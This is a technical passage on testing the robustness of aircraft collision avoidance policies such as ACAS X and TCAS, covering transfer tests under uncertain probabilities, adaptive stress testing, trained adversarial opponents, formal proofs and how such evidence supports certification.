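Cubuktepe and colleagues ran a transfer test on policies that already allow for uncertain probabilities. Their aircraft problem is two-dimensional, with 900 cells for relative position and 100 for relative speed. Each second, the ownship chooses how to change its acceleration, while the intruder accelerates at random. The ownship can locate the intruder only to within 300 feet, and the probability that its pilot is responsive at any given time lies between 0.70 and 0.90. The model has 476,009 states.

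A policy succeeds if the ownship reaches its target while staying at least 400 feet from the intruder, so it can fail without a collision.

The three versions of the problem differ only in the range for the probability that the intruder accelerates in one particular direction:

| Version | Range of probabilities |
|---|---|
| A1 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| A2 | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| A3 | 0.4 to 0.6 |

The method described earlier found a policy for each version within minutes. Cubuktepe and colleagues then took the policy for A3, the narrowest range, and calculated that its worst-case probability of success on A1, the widest, was only 0.55.

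That figure is the lowest for any intruder that A1 allows. The A3 policy keeps its original guarantee against an intruder whose probabilities stay between 0.4 and 0.6. A1 adds no manoeuvres, so the whole drop comes from changing the probabilities of the existing ones.

### Three values in an impossible order

Judging the 0.55 requires knowing how well a policy designed for A1 does on A1. Cubuktepe and colleagues give the success probabilities for the three models as 0.997, 0.976 and 0.76, "respectively", which would make 0.997 the value for A1 and 0.76 the value for A3.

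The best achievable success probabilities cannot be 0.997 for A1 and 0.76 for A3. Every intruder in A3 is also in A1, because the range from 0.4 to 0.6 lies inside the range from 0.2 to 0.8. A policy that succeeds with probability 0.997 against the worst intruder in A1 must do at least as well against every intruder in A3, so a designer planning for A3 could use the A1 policy instead of accepting 0.76.

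One possible explanation is that the solver, which finds only local optima, stopped at a bad policy for A3. But it would then have found an almost perfect policy for the hardest version, a worse one for the middle version and a much worse one for the easiest, despite starting from the same uniform policy each time.

It seems more likely that the values are listed in reverse, and that 0.76 belongs to A1 and 0.997 to A3. This is an inference from the way the ranges are nested, and nothing in the paper's text confirms it. It makes a large difference to what the experiment shows:

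| Policy and test | Order as printed | Reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| A3 policy tested on A3 | 0.76 | 0.997 |
| A3 policy tested on A1 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| A1 policy tested on A1 | 0.997 | 0.76 |

In the printed order, planning for the wrong range raises the probability of failure on A1 from 0.3% to 45%, a factor of 150. If the order is reversed, the probability rises from 24% to 45%, slightly less than double.

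The drop also makes sense if the order is reversed. The A3 policy falls from 0.997 to 0.55, a loss of about 0.45. Roughly 0.24 of that comes from the harder problem, since even the policy designed for A1 reaches only 0.76. The remaining 0.21 comes from using a policy that was not designed for A1. In the printed order, the problem would have to get easier as the intruder gained freedom.

Either way, the A3 policy does worse on A1 than a policy designed for A1, so the experiment supports planning for a wide enough range. The strength of that support depends on which order is right. Cubuktepe and colleagues also report only this one comparison, and not how the A1 policy does on A3, which would show how much the extra caution reduces performance when the intruder is milder. The nesting guarantees only that the A1 policy does no worse on A3 than on A1.

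### The same problem with less reliable sensors

An earlier aircraft experiment by Suilen and colleagues shows the expected pattern. They tested three settings for the probability that the ownship observes the intruder correctly: exactly 0.95, between 0.90 and 0.95, and between 0.75 and 0.95. For each, they searched for policies that avoid a collision for 40 seconds with at least a given probability. The table shows how long the solver took to find such a policy.

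| Required probability of no collision | Exactly 0.95 | 0.90 to 0.95 | 0.75 to 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 6 s | 40 s | 107 s |
| 0.93 | 137 s | 637 s | 1,314 s |
| 0.95 | 274 s | 1,476 s | not met |
| 0.97 | 340 s | not met | not met |

The strictest target that the solver could meet fell from 0.97 to 0.93 as the range widened and the worst sensor accuracy fell from 0.95 to 0.75. This is the order that the argument above requires, because the ranges are nested like those of A1, A2 and A3.

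Suilen and colleagues computed a new policy for each range and tested it on that same range, so this was not a transfer test. Their results show how much harder the problem becomes, but not how badly a policy designed for accurate sensors would do with poor ones.

Targets marked "not met" may still be achievable, because the solver finds only local optima and its policies have no memory. The intruder is the same in all three columns, so a policy that passes this test can tolerate a less reliable sensor but has not been tested against a more aggressive intruder.

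### A satellite that may miss its orbit

Cubuktepe and colleagues use a spacecraft experiment to compare policies that ignore uncertainty with policies that plan for it. A satellite can follow any of 36 natural motion trajectories, on which it drifts without using fuel. It can switch between two trajectories where they pass within 250 kilometres of each other. Switching uses fuel and may fail, leaving the satellite on an unintended nearby trajectory. The satellite must complete one orbit without coming close to another object. Its sensors distinguish only 40 locations along each trajectory.

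The probability that a switch leads to the intended trajectory is uncertain, as is the probability that the satellite locates the other objects correctly. Both lie between 0.50 and 0.95.

That range makes a large difference to a plan with several steps. If a plan needs four switches in a row to succeed, and each works with probability 0.95, the plan works 81% of the time. At 0.50 it works only 6% of the time. A planner that assumes switches are reliable will not account for this risk, so the plan must be evaluated over the whole range to show why it should be avoided.

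Cubuktepe and colleagues computed policies for four versions of the problem using a single value for each probability, then calculated how those policies performed in the worst case when the probabilities could vary within ranges. All four missed the target. Ignoring the uncertainty raised the probability of a close encounter by up to 60 percentage points. Computing policies that accounted for the ranges took roughly ten times as long.

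The wording suggests that the 60 points are the difference between the two kinds of policy on the same uncertain model, in which case using the wrong policy explains the whole difference. If they are instead the drop in a frozen policy's own score, some of that drop comes from the problem becoming harder, as in the aircraft example. Sixty points is also the largest difference observed, not the average. Cubuktepe and colleagues do not state which single values they used in planning, and these matter because a plan made for switches that work 95% of the time will lose much more performance when they work 50% of the time than a plan made for 70% will.

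None of the objects in this experiment reacts to the satellite. The uncertainty is in the satellite's own sensors and its ability to reach its intended trajectory, which matters a great deal when avoiding debris. A test against a hostile satellite would have to model how that satellite responds to each switch.

### Why a score drops

If a frozen policy does worse on a new model, the loss can be split into two parts:

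loss = (best score on old model − best score on new model) + (best score on new model − frozen policy's score on new model)

This assumes that a higher score is better and that the frozen policy was the best one for the old model. The first part measures how much harder the problem has become, and the second measures how much the ownship loses by using the wrong policy.

If the new intruder makes the problem itself harder, a new policy will recover little of the lost performance, and the designer has to change something else, such as the ownship's detection range or climb rate. But if the loss occurs because the policy is wrong for the new model, replanning for a wider set of intruders may recover most of it, as it did for the pilots who respond late.

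In practice nobody knows the best possible score on a large, partly observed model, so the engineer has to compare the frozen policy with the best policy the solver found. If the solver did badly on the new model, that standard is too low, and both the frozen policy's performance and the difficulty of the problem are overestimated. If the solver did badly on the old model, the frozen policy's score was already low there and may hardly drop on the new one.

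Engineers can detect some of these errors by testing every policy on every model. If the frozen policy performs better than the one designed for the test model, the one designed for that model cannot be the best available. The pilot-response study had a similar result with the pilot who carries on: the logic designed for that pilot had 67.3 NMACs per million, while the logic designed for the other random pilot had 64.5. The difference is small enough that it could be sampling error. Each logic also minimised a total penalty that included alerts and reversals, so the logic designed for a pilot need not have the fewest NMACs with that pilot.

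When one uncertainty set lies inside another, their scores must follow the same order, and this requirement reveals the problem with the values for A1 and A3. Running the A1 policy on A3 would settle the question in a single calculation. If the printed order is right, the A1 policy would score at least 0.997 on A3, which would show that the solver had missed a much better policy for A3.

A third check is to calculate how well the ownship could do if it always knew the true state. Robust value iteration solves that version efficiently, and no policy with imperfect sensors can beat the result. Suppose an ownship with perfect information could reach 0.80 on A1. A better solver could then add at most 0.04 to a policy that reaches 0.76. If the limit were 0.99, the engineer would still not know whether the sensors or the solver caused the shortfall.

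The two policies should also have the same amount of memory. In a version of the satellite problem that counted fuel, with narrower ranges of 0.90 to 0.95, the expected cost was 178 newton-seconds for a policy without memory and 153 for one with five memory states. If the frozen policy has memory and the comparison policy does not, the comparison will understate how much the wrong model worsens performance.

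### More recent tests

Several newer experiments described in earlier sections have part of this structure. At the highest corruption rate that Zongo and colleagues (2026) tested on their delivery drones, the robustly trained policy had about 13 fewer NMACs per episode than the ordinary one, so at least that many of the ordinary policy's NMACs came from using the wrong policy. The number may be higher, because a policy trained for that corruption rate might have had even fewer.

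Planning for a single model does not always lead to a loss, as Galesloot and colleagues' results on the game Evade (2024) show.

Mehlman and Falco's two satellite projects (2024 and 2025) changed the opponent between training and testing, but neither included a policy trained specifically for the test opponent. In the 2024 project, the satellite completed 48.5% of its missions against hand-written pursuers. Without a policy trained against those pursuers, there is no way to tell whether the best possible completion rate was 50% or 95%.

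## Searching for encounters that defeat the system

A transfer test covers only the intruders that an engineer has thought of. Engineers can look for others through *stress testing*, in which a program searches simulated encounters for failures, or by training an opponent to cause failures. They can also try to prove that no failure exists within stated limits.

### Sweeping the parameters

The simplest search varies a few quantities that make an encounter difficult, such as the vertical rates, accelerations and miss distances that Katz and colleagues mention. The engineer chooses several values of each and simulates the combinations. Smith searched this way for the worst blunders on parallel approaches.

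Six quantities with ten values each give a million encounters, which a computer can handle. But if the intruder can also climb, descend or stay level in each of 40 seconds, it has about 12 billion billion possible paths. The engineer has to restrict the intruder to a few simple patterns, and will miss any failure that needs a different pattern, such as a turn that reverses just as the ownship's pilot starts to respond. Katz and colleagues note that it may be difficult to list every challenging scenario by hand.

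### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to choose the manoeuvres. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) applied it to prototypes of ACAS X in *Adaptive Stress Testing*.

The method treats the simulator as a *black box*, so the search program needs no access to its internal workings. This mattered because the US Federal Aviation Administration supplied the prototype as compiled software with its internal state hidden. After each simulated second, the search program receives only how likely the latest events were, whether an NMAC has occurred, and how close the aircraft came.

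The program's actions are the *disturbances*, meaning everything in the simulation that would normally be left to chance. These could include wind or sensor errors, but in the ACAS X studies they were the pilots' own commands. If x is the disturbance in state s, and p(x | s) its probability under the traffic model, the reward is:

- R_E, a constant of zero or more, if the encounter ends in an NMAC
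- −d, where d is the miss distance, if it ends without one
- log p(x | s) for every step before the end

Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the last part favours paths made up of likely events. Suppose R_E is zero. A path that misses by 600 feet and has a total log-probability of −40 scores −640. Two paths that end in an NMAC score only their log-probabilities, −60 and −45. The path scoring −45 ranks highest and is about three million times as likely as the other NMAC path.

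R_E, the reward for finding a failure, must be large enough that every failure scores higher than every near miss. If R_E were zero, a 150-foot miss with a log-probability of −20 would score −170, while an NMAC with a log-probability of −200 would score only −200.

### Tree search through random seeds

The simulator draws the pilots' commands at random, so the program cannot set them directly. Instead, for each second of the encounter, it picks a *seed*, the starting value for the formula that generates the random numbers. The same seed always produces the same numbers, so a list of seeds fixes the whole path. The program can return to any earlier moment by restarting the simulator and replaying the list up to that point, and an engineer can reproduce a failure in the same way.

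The program looks for good lists with *Monte Carlo tree search*. Each branch of the tree is a seed, and each repetition simulates one complete encounter:

1. Starting from the beginning of the encounter, follow seeds already in the tree, and occasionally add a new one.
2. On reaching a point that is not yet in the tree, add it.
3. Choose random seeds from there to the end of the encounter.
4. Add up the rewards and update the average for every seed along the way.

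When choosing among existing seeds, the program takes the one with the highest value of

average reward + c · √(log N / n)

where N is the number of visits to that point and n the number of times the program has tried that seed there. Lee and colleagues set c to 100. After 100 visits, a seed tried four times gets a bonus of about 107 and one tried 50 times gets about 30. The program therefore picks the less-tried seed unless its average is more than 77 points worse. This keeps it from settling too early on the first promising path.

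Lee and colleagues compared this tree search with random sampling on a laptop, giving each the same computing time. Tree search found more near mid-air collisions (NMACs) as the time increased, while random sampling found none.

### Why look for the most likely failure

In many settings a failure is almost always possible. Lee and colleagues give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into another driver's lane at the last moment. A search for any failure would return many cases like this that no design could prevent. Ranking failures by likelihood helps engineers decide which to fix first.

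Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, add that the probability of the most likely failure is an upper limit on the probability of every other one. This limit applies to each path separately, so if the most likely failure has a probability of one in a billion, a million paths that are about as likely could still add up to one in 1,000. Engineers who want the total probability need importance sampling or a similar method. The limit also fails if the search has missed the most likely path, and Koren and colleagues warn that the search can get stuck on a local optimum.

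The ranking is only as accurate as the traffic model. A pursuit is extremely unlikely under a model of ordinary pilots, so the reward penalizes it heavily. The seeds also limit the search, because the simulator draws each command from the traffic model, and a few thousand simulations will hardly ever include a command with a probability of one in a billion. Adaptive stress testing in this form therefore looks for unlucky encounters in ordinary traffic rather than for hostile intruders.

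### Two and three aircraft

In the ACAS X studies, every aircraft carried the same prototype, and the sensors had no errors. Pilots began to obey a first advisory after exactly five seconds and later advisories after three. During the first delay they flew as they had intended, and during later delays they kept following the previous advisory. The search program controlled what every pilot intended to do, including the ownship's, and kept controlling turns and speed after the pilots began to obey.

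| | Two aircraft | Three aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Starting positions | Drawn from the radar-based traffic model | Evenly spaced on a circle, heading for its centre |
| Searches | 100 | 100 |
| Simulated encounters per search | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Searches that found an NMAC | 18 | 25 |

The searches started from positions likely to lead to an NMAC, and each reported the best of 2,000 attempts to cause one, so the 18% is not a failure rate for ACAS X. The two columns are also hard to compare because their starting positions came from different models.

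Lee and colleagues sorted the two-aircraft failures by hand. Several involved aircraft that crossed in altitude during the five-second delay, so a pilot told to climb started from below the intruder. In others, one aircraft turned unusually fast, which left less time to react, or a level aircraft suddenly accelerated vertically towards the other just before they passed. Some pilots flew against the advisory for the whole delay and then obeyed it. The prototype usually prevented an NMAC in these cases, and failed mainly when the pilots manoeuvred very aggressively. Most of the NMACs had more than one cause.

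The most useful discovery came from encounters with three aircraft. Like TCAS, ACAS X sends coordination messages between pairs of aircraft, so one aircraft can receive contradictory messages from two others. It normally stays level while they go around it. In some encounters, all three aircraft received contradictory messages, so they all flew the same vertical rate and converged. This is a design fault that can appear without any unusual pilot behaviour. The ACAS X developers already knew about it and were working on it.

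The studies could not have reproduced the Überlingen collision, in which a crew kept descending against its advisory. Their simulated pilots always complied fully once the delay was over, whatever seeds were chosen.

### Comparing ACAS X with TCAS

Some encounters would defeat any system, so *differential stress testing* looks for those in which one system fails and another does not. The program feeds the same seeds to two simulators, one with the system under test and one with the baseline. It receives a reward when the first simulation ends in an NMAC or a close miss, and when the second keeps the aircraft far apart. As before, the log-probabilities of both paths also count toward the reward.

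Lee and colleagues ran 2,700 searches in each direction with a later ACAS X prototype and TCAS version 7.1 and kept the ten best paths from each search.

| System that failed | System that did not | Paths with an NMAC | Starting positions they came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS X | TCAS | 28 | 10 |
| TCAS | ACAS X | 39 | 22 |

The starting positions are a better basis for comparison than the 39% difference in the number of paths, which Lee and colleagues emphasise, because ten paths from one search may be nearly identical. If the two systems were equally likely to be the one that failed, a split at least as uneven as 22 to 10 would occur about one time in 20. Ordinary simulation provides stronger evidence that ACAS X is safer. In one set of 75 million encounters, the same prototype had 17% fewer NMACs than TCAS.

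The differential search is more useful for showing where each system is weak. ACAS X alerts later than TCAS, which avoids unnecessary alerts but can leave too little time when vertical rates are high. In one encounter, two aircraft approached each other vertically, each at more than 70 feet per second. ACAS X instructed both to level off, but they crossed in altitude before the pilots could respond. It then strengthened its advisories in the same directions, which brought the aircraft back together. With TCAS, the aircraft received no instructions and passed safely.

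The TCAS failures often involved reversals. In one nearly head-on encounter, TCAS issued its first instructions just as the aircraft crossed in altitude, so following them brought the aircraft closer together. TCAS then reversed both instructions, but the aircraft crossed a second time before the pilots responded, and the reversed manoeuvres led to a third crossing and an NMAC. ACAS X alerted slightly earlier and did not reverse its first instructions.

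### An opponent trained against a frozen policy

A failure path from a stress test is a fixed sequence of actions. A hostile pilot would watch the ownship and respond to it, so a harder test is to train an intruder whose only goal is to defeat the finished policy.

Freezing the policy makes this training simpler. In a game with two learners, each has to deal with an opponent that keeps changing. If the ownship's policy π is fixed, it becomes part of the intruder's surroundings, and the intruder faces an ordinary Markov decision process:

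T′(s, b, s′) = Σₐ π(a | s) · T(s, a, b, s′)

Here b is the intruder's action, and π(a | s) is the probability that the ownship takes action a in state s. Any reinforcement learning method can then search for the intruder's best response by running many encounters against the ownship's policy, without using any information about how the policy works.

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) showed how effective a trained adversary can be. The adversaries faced simulated robots that had learned games such as sumo wrestling and penalty shootouts by self-play, over 680 million to 1.36 billion training steps. The adversaries trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many.

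In one game, a runner tries to get past a blocker. A normal blocker won 47% of the time, while the adversary won 86% without ever standing up, by lying on the ground in positions that made the runner fall over. When Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of its games against the adversary, so the adversary had been winning by confusing the runner. This change also made the runner worse against a normal blocker, which then won 78% of the time.

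Blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of games. Testing the runner against normal and random opponents would therefore have missed the weakness. The attack worked much less well on four-legged robots, which receive fewer measurements of their opponent's body. An ownship usually receives only a few numbers about an intruder, so it may be harder to confuse, though an intruder can also defeat it by flying well.

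### Policies that no opponent can exploit

*Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning* (Gleave, 2020) points out that a policy at a Nash equilibrium would not be exploitable in a *zero-sum* game, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss.

Suppose two aircraft at the same height each choose to climb 100 feet, descend 100 feet or stay level, without seeing the other's choice. They collide if they make the same choice. If the ownship always climbs, an intruder trained against it will learn to climb too, and will hit it every time. If the ownship chooses each move with probability one third, every intruder hits it one third of the time, however long it trains.

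An unexploitable policy can still fail often. Its failure rate cannot exceed the value of the game, but if the intruder could see the ownship's move before choosing its own, that value would be a 100% collision rate. Ordinary traffic is not zero-sum, because other pilots also want to avoid a collision. Gleave and colleagues note that in cooperative activities such as driving, even the best policy may be exploitable.

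A trained adversary's win rate is a lower bound on how exploitable a policy is. If the adversary wins 86% of the time, the best possible opponent wins at least that often. A low win rate, such as 5%, is also only a lower bound, so a better opponent may still win much more often.

In collision avoidance, the intruder in such a test also needs realistic limits, or it will defeat any ownship. *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (Czempin and Gleave, 2022) describes a driving study by Kuutti and colleagues in which victims were vulnerable even to attacks limited to collisions they could have prevented.

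### Defences and new attacks

Training a victim further against the adversary that beat it can protect it from that adversary without protecting it from new ones. When Gleave and colleagues did this with the runner, the adversary's win rate fell to about 10%, but a new adversary trained against the improved runner won at least as often as the first had before the retraining. The new adversary had to trip the runner physically instead of confusing it, which Gleave and colleagues take as a sign of some progress. The runner also became slightly worse against normal blockers.

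Czempin and Gleave instead trained the victim against a population of opponents. In a simple game of laser tag, they used 20 to 80 opponents, and adversaries needed more training to beat victims that had faced larger populations. Every opponent trains for as long as the victim, so a population of 80 requires 81 times as much training in total as the victim alone.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an adversary that beat KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human, even when KataGo examined up to ten million positions per move. One of the researchers learned to repeat the attack without a computer's help.

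*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested three defences, and newly trained adversaries beat all of them. After the developers of the Go program KataGo added examples of the attack to its training, the original adversary stopped winning. Training the adversary further, with 8% of the computing power used for the defence, brought its win rate back to 92%. Nine alternating rounds of attack and defence produced a version of KataGo that beat all the earlier adversaries, but a new adversary trained with less than 5% of that version's computing power won 81% of its games against it. Using a different type of neural network did not remove the weakness either.

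More recent results are similar. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a study of a fighting game, reports that an opponent trained against one frozen policy won more than 90% of its games from either side. Training against a growing collection of opponents made policies harder to exploit, but human players could still beat them fairly consistently with simple tactics. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a defence that works against a single, known attacker but fails when the attackers retrain and their number changes.

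None of these experiments involved aircraft, and a robot falling over is weak evidence of how ACAS X would behave. But the experiments do show that a policy's success against the opponents it trained with does not reliably predict its success against a new one. Mehlman and Falco's finished satellite policy, for example, was never tested against a pursuer trained against it.

### Proving that an advisory is safe

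No search, however long, can cover every possible encounter, but a proof can, even over an infinite range of speeds and positions, if the engineer can describe the encounter mathematically.

Checking ACAS X directly is impractical because its core table has about 29 million regions between grid points, which lead to at least half a trillion cases (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021, *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*). Researchers therefore start with a simpler proof. For each advisory, they define a *safe region* of situations and prove that a pilot who follows the advisory in any of them will avoid a near mid-air collision (NMAC). They can then check whether the table issues each advisory only inside its safe region.

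Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, did this with a *hybrid system*, a model that combines continuous motion with sudden events such as a new advisory. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) gives the form of their basic theorem, where L means that the current advisory is safe:

(init ∧ L) → [((advisory; ?L ∪ skip); acc; motion)*] nocol

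In each round, the system either issues a new advisory that satisfies L or keeps the old one. The ownship then accelerates in a way the advisory permits, and both aircraft move. The star allows any number of rounds, and the square brackets mean that the conclusion, no collision, holds however the rounds turn out. The condition "init" contains simple facts, such as that certain constants are not negative.

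In these proofs, the intruder flies in a straight line at constant horizontal and vertical speed. Suppose it is flying level at the ownship's altitude, and the system orders the ownship to climb at 1,500 feet per minute. With a five-second delay and an acceleration of a quarter of g, the ownship needs about 10.6 seconds to gain 100 feet. The climb is therefore safe if the intruder takes longer than that to come within 500 feet horizontally. At a closing speed of 800 feet per second, the intruder must be at least 9,000 feet away when the climb is ordered.

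Researchers compared the safe regions with an ACAS X table and proved that parts of the table were safe. They also found counterexamples, in which following the table's advice did not guarantee safety. A counterexample does not always mean a near mid-air collision (NMAC), because the basic theorem requires one advisory to be safe without any later correction, while ACAS X can strengthen or reverse its advice. Later proofs therefore also cover advisories that are safe for a limited time or that a second advisory can make safe.

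### Proofs with a manoeuvring intruder

Cleaveland and colleagues replaced the straight-line intruder with a second player. Their proofs cover different intruder manoeuvres in separate models:

| Model | What the intruder may do |
|---|---|
| Earlier hybrid-system proofs | Fly straight at constant horizontal and vertical speed |
| Game with vertical manoeuvres | Change its vertical speed at any time, with acceleration up to a limit c |
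| Game with horizontal manoeuvres | Change direction, and so the closing speed, within limits |

The intruder has an advantage because it picks its acceleration after the ownship does. The theorem states that the ownship can still always avoid a collision if it starts in the safe region and c is small enough for the ownship to overcome. No such theorem could cover an intruder that is strictly more manoeuvrable than the ownship, because the ownship could not always avoid it.

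Even a small c changes the safe region considerably. If the intruder in the climb above accelerates upwards at one foot per second squared from the moment of the advisory, the ownship needs about 15.2 seconds, instead of 10.6, to get 100 feet above it. If the ownship then holds 1,500 feet per minute, the intruder eventually climbs faster and closes the gap back to less than 100 feet about 35 seconds after the advisory.

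The ownship then has to climb faster than the advisory's minimum, which the model allows. The theorem guarantees that a suitable manoeuvre exists, but not that a pilot who does only the minimum will be safe against every intruder.

### Neural networks in place of the table

The ACAS X table takes up a lot of memory, so researchers have trained much smaller neural networks to reproduce its scores. A network may differ from the table between the points used in training, and nobody can test it on every input. Katz and colleagues describe these networks as one of the first applications of *neural network verification*, which uses formal methods to prove properties of a network.

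One such property is that the network always recommends an upward manoeuvre when both aircraft are flying level and the intruder is below. A proof of this property covers every position and speed in the stated range, but it does not account for intruder manoeuvres because it concerns only the advice at a single moment.

*Reachability analysis* extends the check to a whole encounter. The engineer divides the possible situations into small cells and calculates which advisories the network could give anywhere in each cell. The engineer then finds every cell the aircraft could reach in the next step, and repeats this until the encounter ends. If no reachable cell contains an NMAC, an NMAC is impossible under the assumed motion.

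The proof covers only the intruder manoeuvres allowed by the motion it assumes. Suppose a cell contains intruders 200 to 300 feet above the ownship whose relative height is changing by between −10 and 0 feet per second, and the network issues no advisory. If both aircraft fly straight, the intruder will be 100 to 300 feet above the ownship after ten seconds. If the intruder can accelerate vertically at up to 8 feet per second squared, it could be anywhere from 300 feet below to 700 feet above. A proof that assumes straight flight would not cover the accelerating intruder.

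The calculation usually includes some situations that cannot occur, because exact boundaries are too complicated to track. A cell that fails the check may therefore be safe. *A Method for Formal Verification of Neural Network Collision Avoidance Controller* applies this kind of check to a small network that learned collision avoidance by reinforcement learning instead of copying the ACAS X table. It divides relative altitude, relative vertical speed and time to horizontal conflict into 23.2 million cells. Proving the 185,000 critical cells safe would rule out every collision in the model. The check succeeded for only 21,400 of them, about 12%, so the rest remained unproven and there was no guarantee for the network as a whole.

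### What a clean result means

The three methods can all finish without finding a failure, but the result means something different in each case.

| Method | Meaning of a clean result | What could still defeat the system |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive stress testing | The search found no failure within its budget | A path the search missed, or behaviour the traffic model makes very rare |
| Trained opponent | This opponent found no way to win | An opponent with more training, another learning method or different abilities |
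| Proof | No failure is possible under the assumptions | An intruder, pilot or sensor outside the assumptions, or software that differs from the model |

In the two-aircraft study, 82 of the 100 searches found no NMAC. Lee and colleagues point out that in such cases either no NMAC was reachable from that starting position or the program failed to find one. More searching makes the second explanation less likely but cannot rule it out. The same uncertainty applies when a trained opponent finds no NMAC, and its training may also have gone badly.

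If a search or an opponent causes a near mid-air collision (NMAC), an engineer can replay the encounter, and the only doubt is whether the simulation is realistic. A failed proof is harder to interpret, because it may mean that the system is unsafe, that the approximation was too coarse, or that nobody has yet found the right argument.

The methods can also check one another. If a search finds an NMAC in a situation that a proof covers, either the software does not match the model or the simulator breaks one of the proof's assumptions. Engineers can then trace the failure second by second to find out which.

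## Using the results to judge whether a system is reliable

The scores, transfer tests, search results and any proof for a collision avoidance system are valid only for certain intruders, sensors and pilots. The developer should state these conditions next to each result, so that whoever decides whether to accept the system can check whether they match those where it will operate.

### A number with its conditions

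A complete claim has the form

P(success | π, m, A) ≥ x for every intruder m in U

where π is the policy, U is the uncertainty set and A is the list of assumptions about the sensors and the ownship's pilot. For example, the transfer test by Cubuktepe and colleagues supports the claim that the A3 policy succeeds with probability at least 0.55 against every intruder whose chance of accelerating in one particular direction lies between 0.2 and 0.8, if the ownship can locate the intruder to within 300 feet and its pilot is responsive 70 to 90% of the time.

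The claim also needs a definition of success. Katz and colleagues mention proposals to use a smaller near mid-air collision (NMAC) volume for small drones. Adopting one would raise x even if the drone flew exactly as before. If x is an estimate from simulation, the developer should also state the number of encounters and a confidence level.

The claim promises nothing about intruders outside U. Suppose that a share q of all encounters involves such an intruder or breaks an assumption in A. In the worst case the system fails in all of them, so

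P(failure) ≤ (1 − q)(1 − x) + q

With x at 0.999 and q at 1%, the failure rate could be as high as 1.1%. Raising x to 0.9999 lowers that limit only to 1.01%, while reducing q to 0.1% lowers it to 0.2%. Further tuning inside U therefore has almost no effect on the limit, and the developer should widen U, even if x falls somewhat. Nobody knows q for hostile intruders, so whoever judges the system needs a separate result for them.

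### Who chose U, and on what evidence

A developer who chooses U after seeing the results can shrink it until the claim holds. In the earlier pursuit example, a climb guaranteed 100 feet of separation only if the intruder could climb no faster than about 735 feet per minute. A developer who needs a guarantee could write a limit of 700 feet per minute into the claim. That limit may be realistic for a heavily loaded light aircraft, but it would be far too low for an interceptor drone. Reviewers can guard against this by fixing U before the tests and asking for the evidence behind each limit.

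Equipment also restricts U. *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), an accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reproduces an FAA summary of what TCAS II and ACAS Xa, the airliner versions of TCAS and ACAS X, can do about different intruders. A *traffic advisory* is only a warning to the crew, while a *resolution advisory* is an instruction on how to manoeuvre.

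| Intruder's equipment | Protection for the ownship |
|---|---|
| No working transponder and no position broadcast | None |
| Position broadcast only | Traffic advisory, with ACAS Xa only |
| Transponder that does not report altitude | Traffic advisory, up to 15,500 ft |
| Transponder that reports altitude | Traffic and resolution advisories |
| Its own TCAS II or ACAS Xa in full operation | Traffic advisory and coordinated resolution advisories |

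A risk ratio measured against intruders with transponders therefore has no bearing on a glider without one.

Some limits are left over from older technology. TCAS issues no resolution advisories when a descending aircraft is less than 900 feet above the ground. Its designers set such limits because aircraft waiting on the ground were triggering alerts in aircraft coming in to land. Modern transponders can report whether an aircraft is on the ground, but nobody adjusted the limits, according to the NTSB. People who rely on a system may also not know its limits. When investigators asked five airline pilots for the altitude at which TCAS stops issuing resolution advisories, only one answered correctly.

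The assumptions in A can fail without anyone noticing. Of 25 helicopters in one US Army battalion, eight had no recent record of broadcasting their positions. Investigators examined seven of the eight and found the same incorrect transponder setting in each. An analyst who assumed that every helicopter carrying the equipment was broadcasting would have been wrong about almost a third of the fleet.

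### The approval of ACAS X

RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe publish the performance standards for collision avoidance systems. Their committees include regulators, manufacturers, aircraft operators, and pilots' and controllers' unions. The ACAS X standards specify the operating environment, the required performance and the tests, and include the decision logic as computer code. Work on the ACAS Xa standard began in 2013 and finished in 2018.

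Katz and colleagues describe a 15-month tuning cycle during development. Engineers measured safety and alert rates in simulation, changed the logic by hand or with an automated search, and measured again. These measures are mostly averages over simulated traffic, so tuning mainly improves nominal performance.

Katz and colleagues write that other groups often evaluate a new system independently. Their example is a 1983 safety study of TCAS, which doesn't show how independent the checks on ACAS X were. A reviewer should find out who ran each test and whether the developers had already tuned the system on the same encounters.

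In two main series of test flights, the ACAS Xa team flew 279 scripted encounters. They used the data to check their simulation tools, learn what pilots thought of the alerts and find faults. Such flights are not meant to prove that a system is safe, and 279 encounters would be far too few to do so. In the 2010 simulations described earlier, about one encounter in 335 ended in an NMAC when the ownship had no avoidance system. At that rate, an ownship without one would have a 43% chance of getting through 279 encounters without an NMAC.

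A nine-month operational evaluation followed, in which ACAS Xa flew across the United States in unscripted traffic. It led to changes in the traffic advisories and the tracking software.

The last step is to monitor the system in service. TCAS and ACAS X both broadcast a record whenever they issue a resolution advisory, and analysts use these records to look for problems. So far the evidence comes from TCAS, because no ACAS Xa system was in operation when the NTSB completed its report in January 2026.

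| Step | Nominal performance | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated traffic and tuning | Main test | Only behaviour that the encounter model contains |
| Stress tests and proofs | Little information | Rare manoeuvres, within stated limits |
| Scripted flights | Check on the simulator | A few difficult geometries at safe distances |
| Operational evaluation | Alerts in everyday traffic | Only what happens to occur |
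| Monitoring in service | Alerts in everyday traffic | Unexpected behaviour, after it has occurred |

Stress tests tell a reviewer most about robustness, although those run on the ACAS X prototypes did not include a pursuer.

### Why flight tests leave out hostile encounters

Aircraft in flight tests must stay safely apart, so the pilot of a test intruder has to break off before the encounter becomes dangerous. A real attacker would keep closing in, and the last few seconds determine whether the ownship escapes. Cost also limits the number of flights, but a useful test of pursuit needs many attempts by an opponent that learns from its failures.

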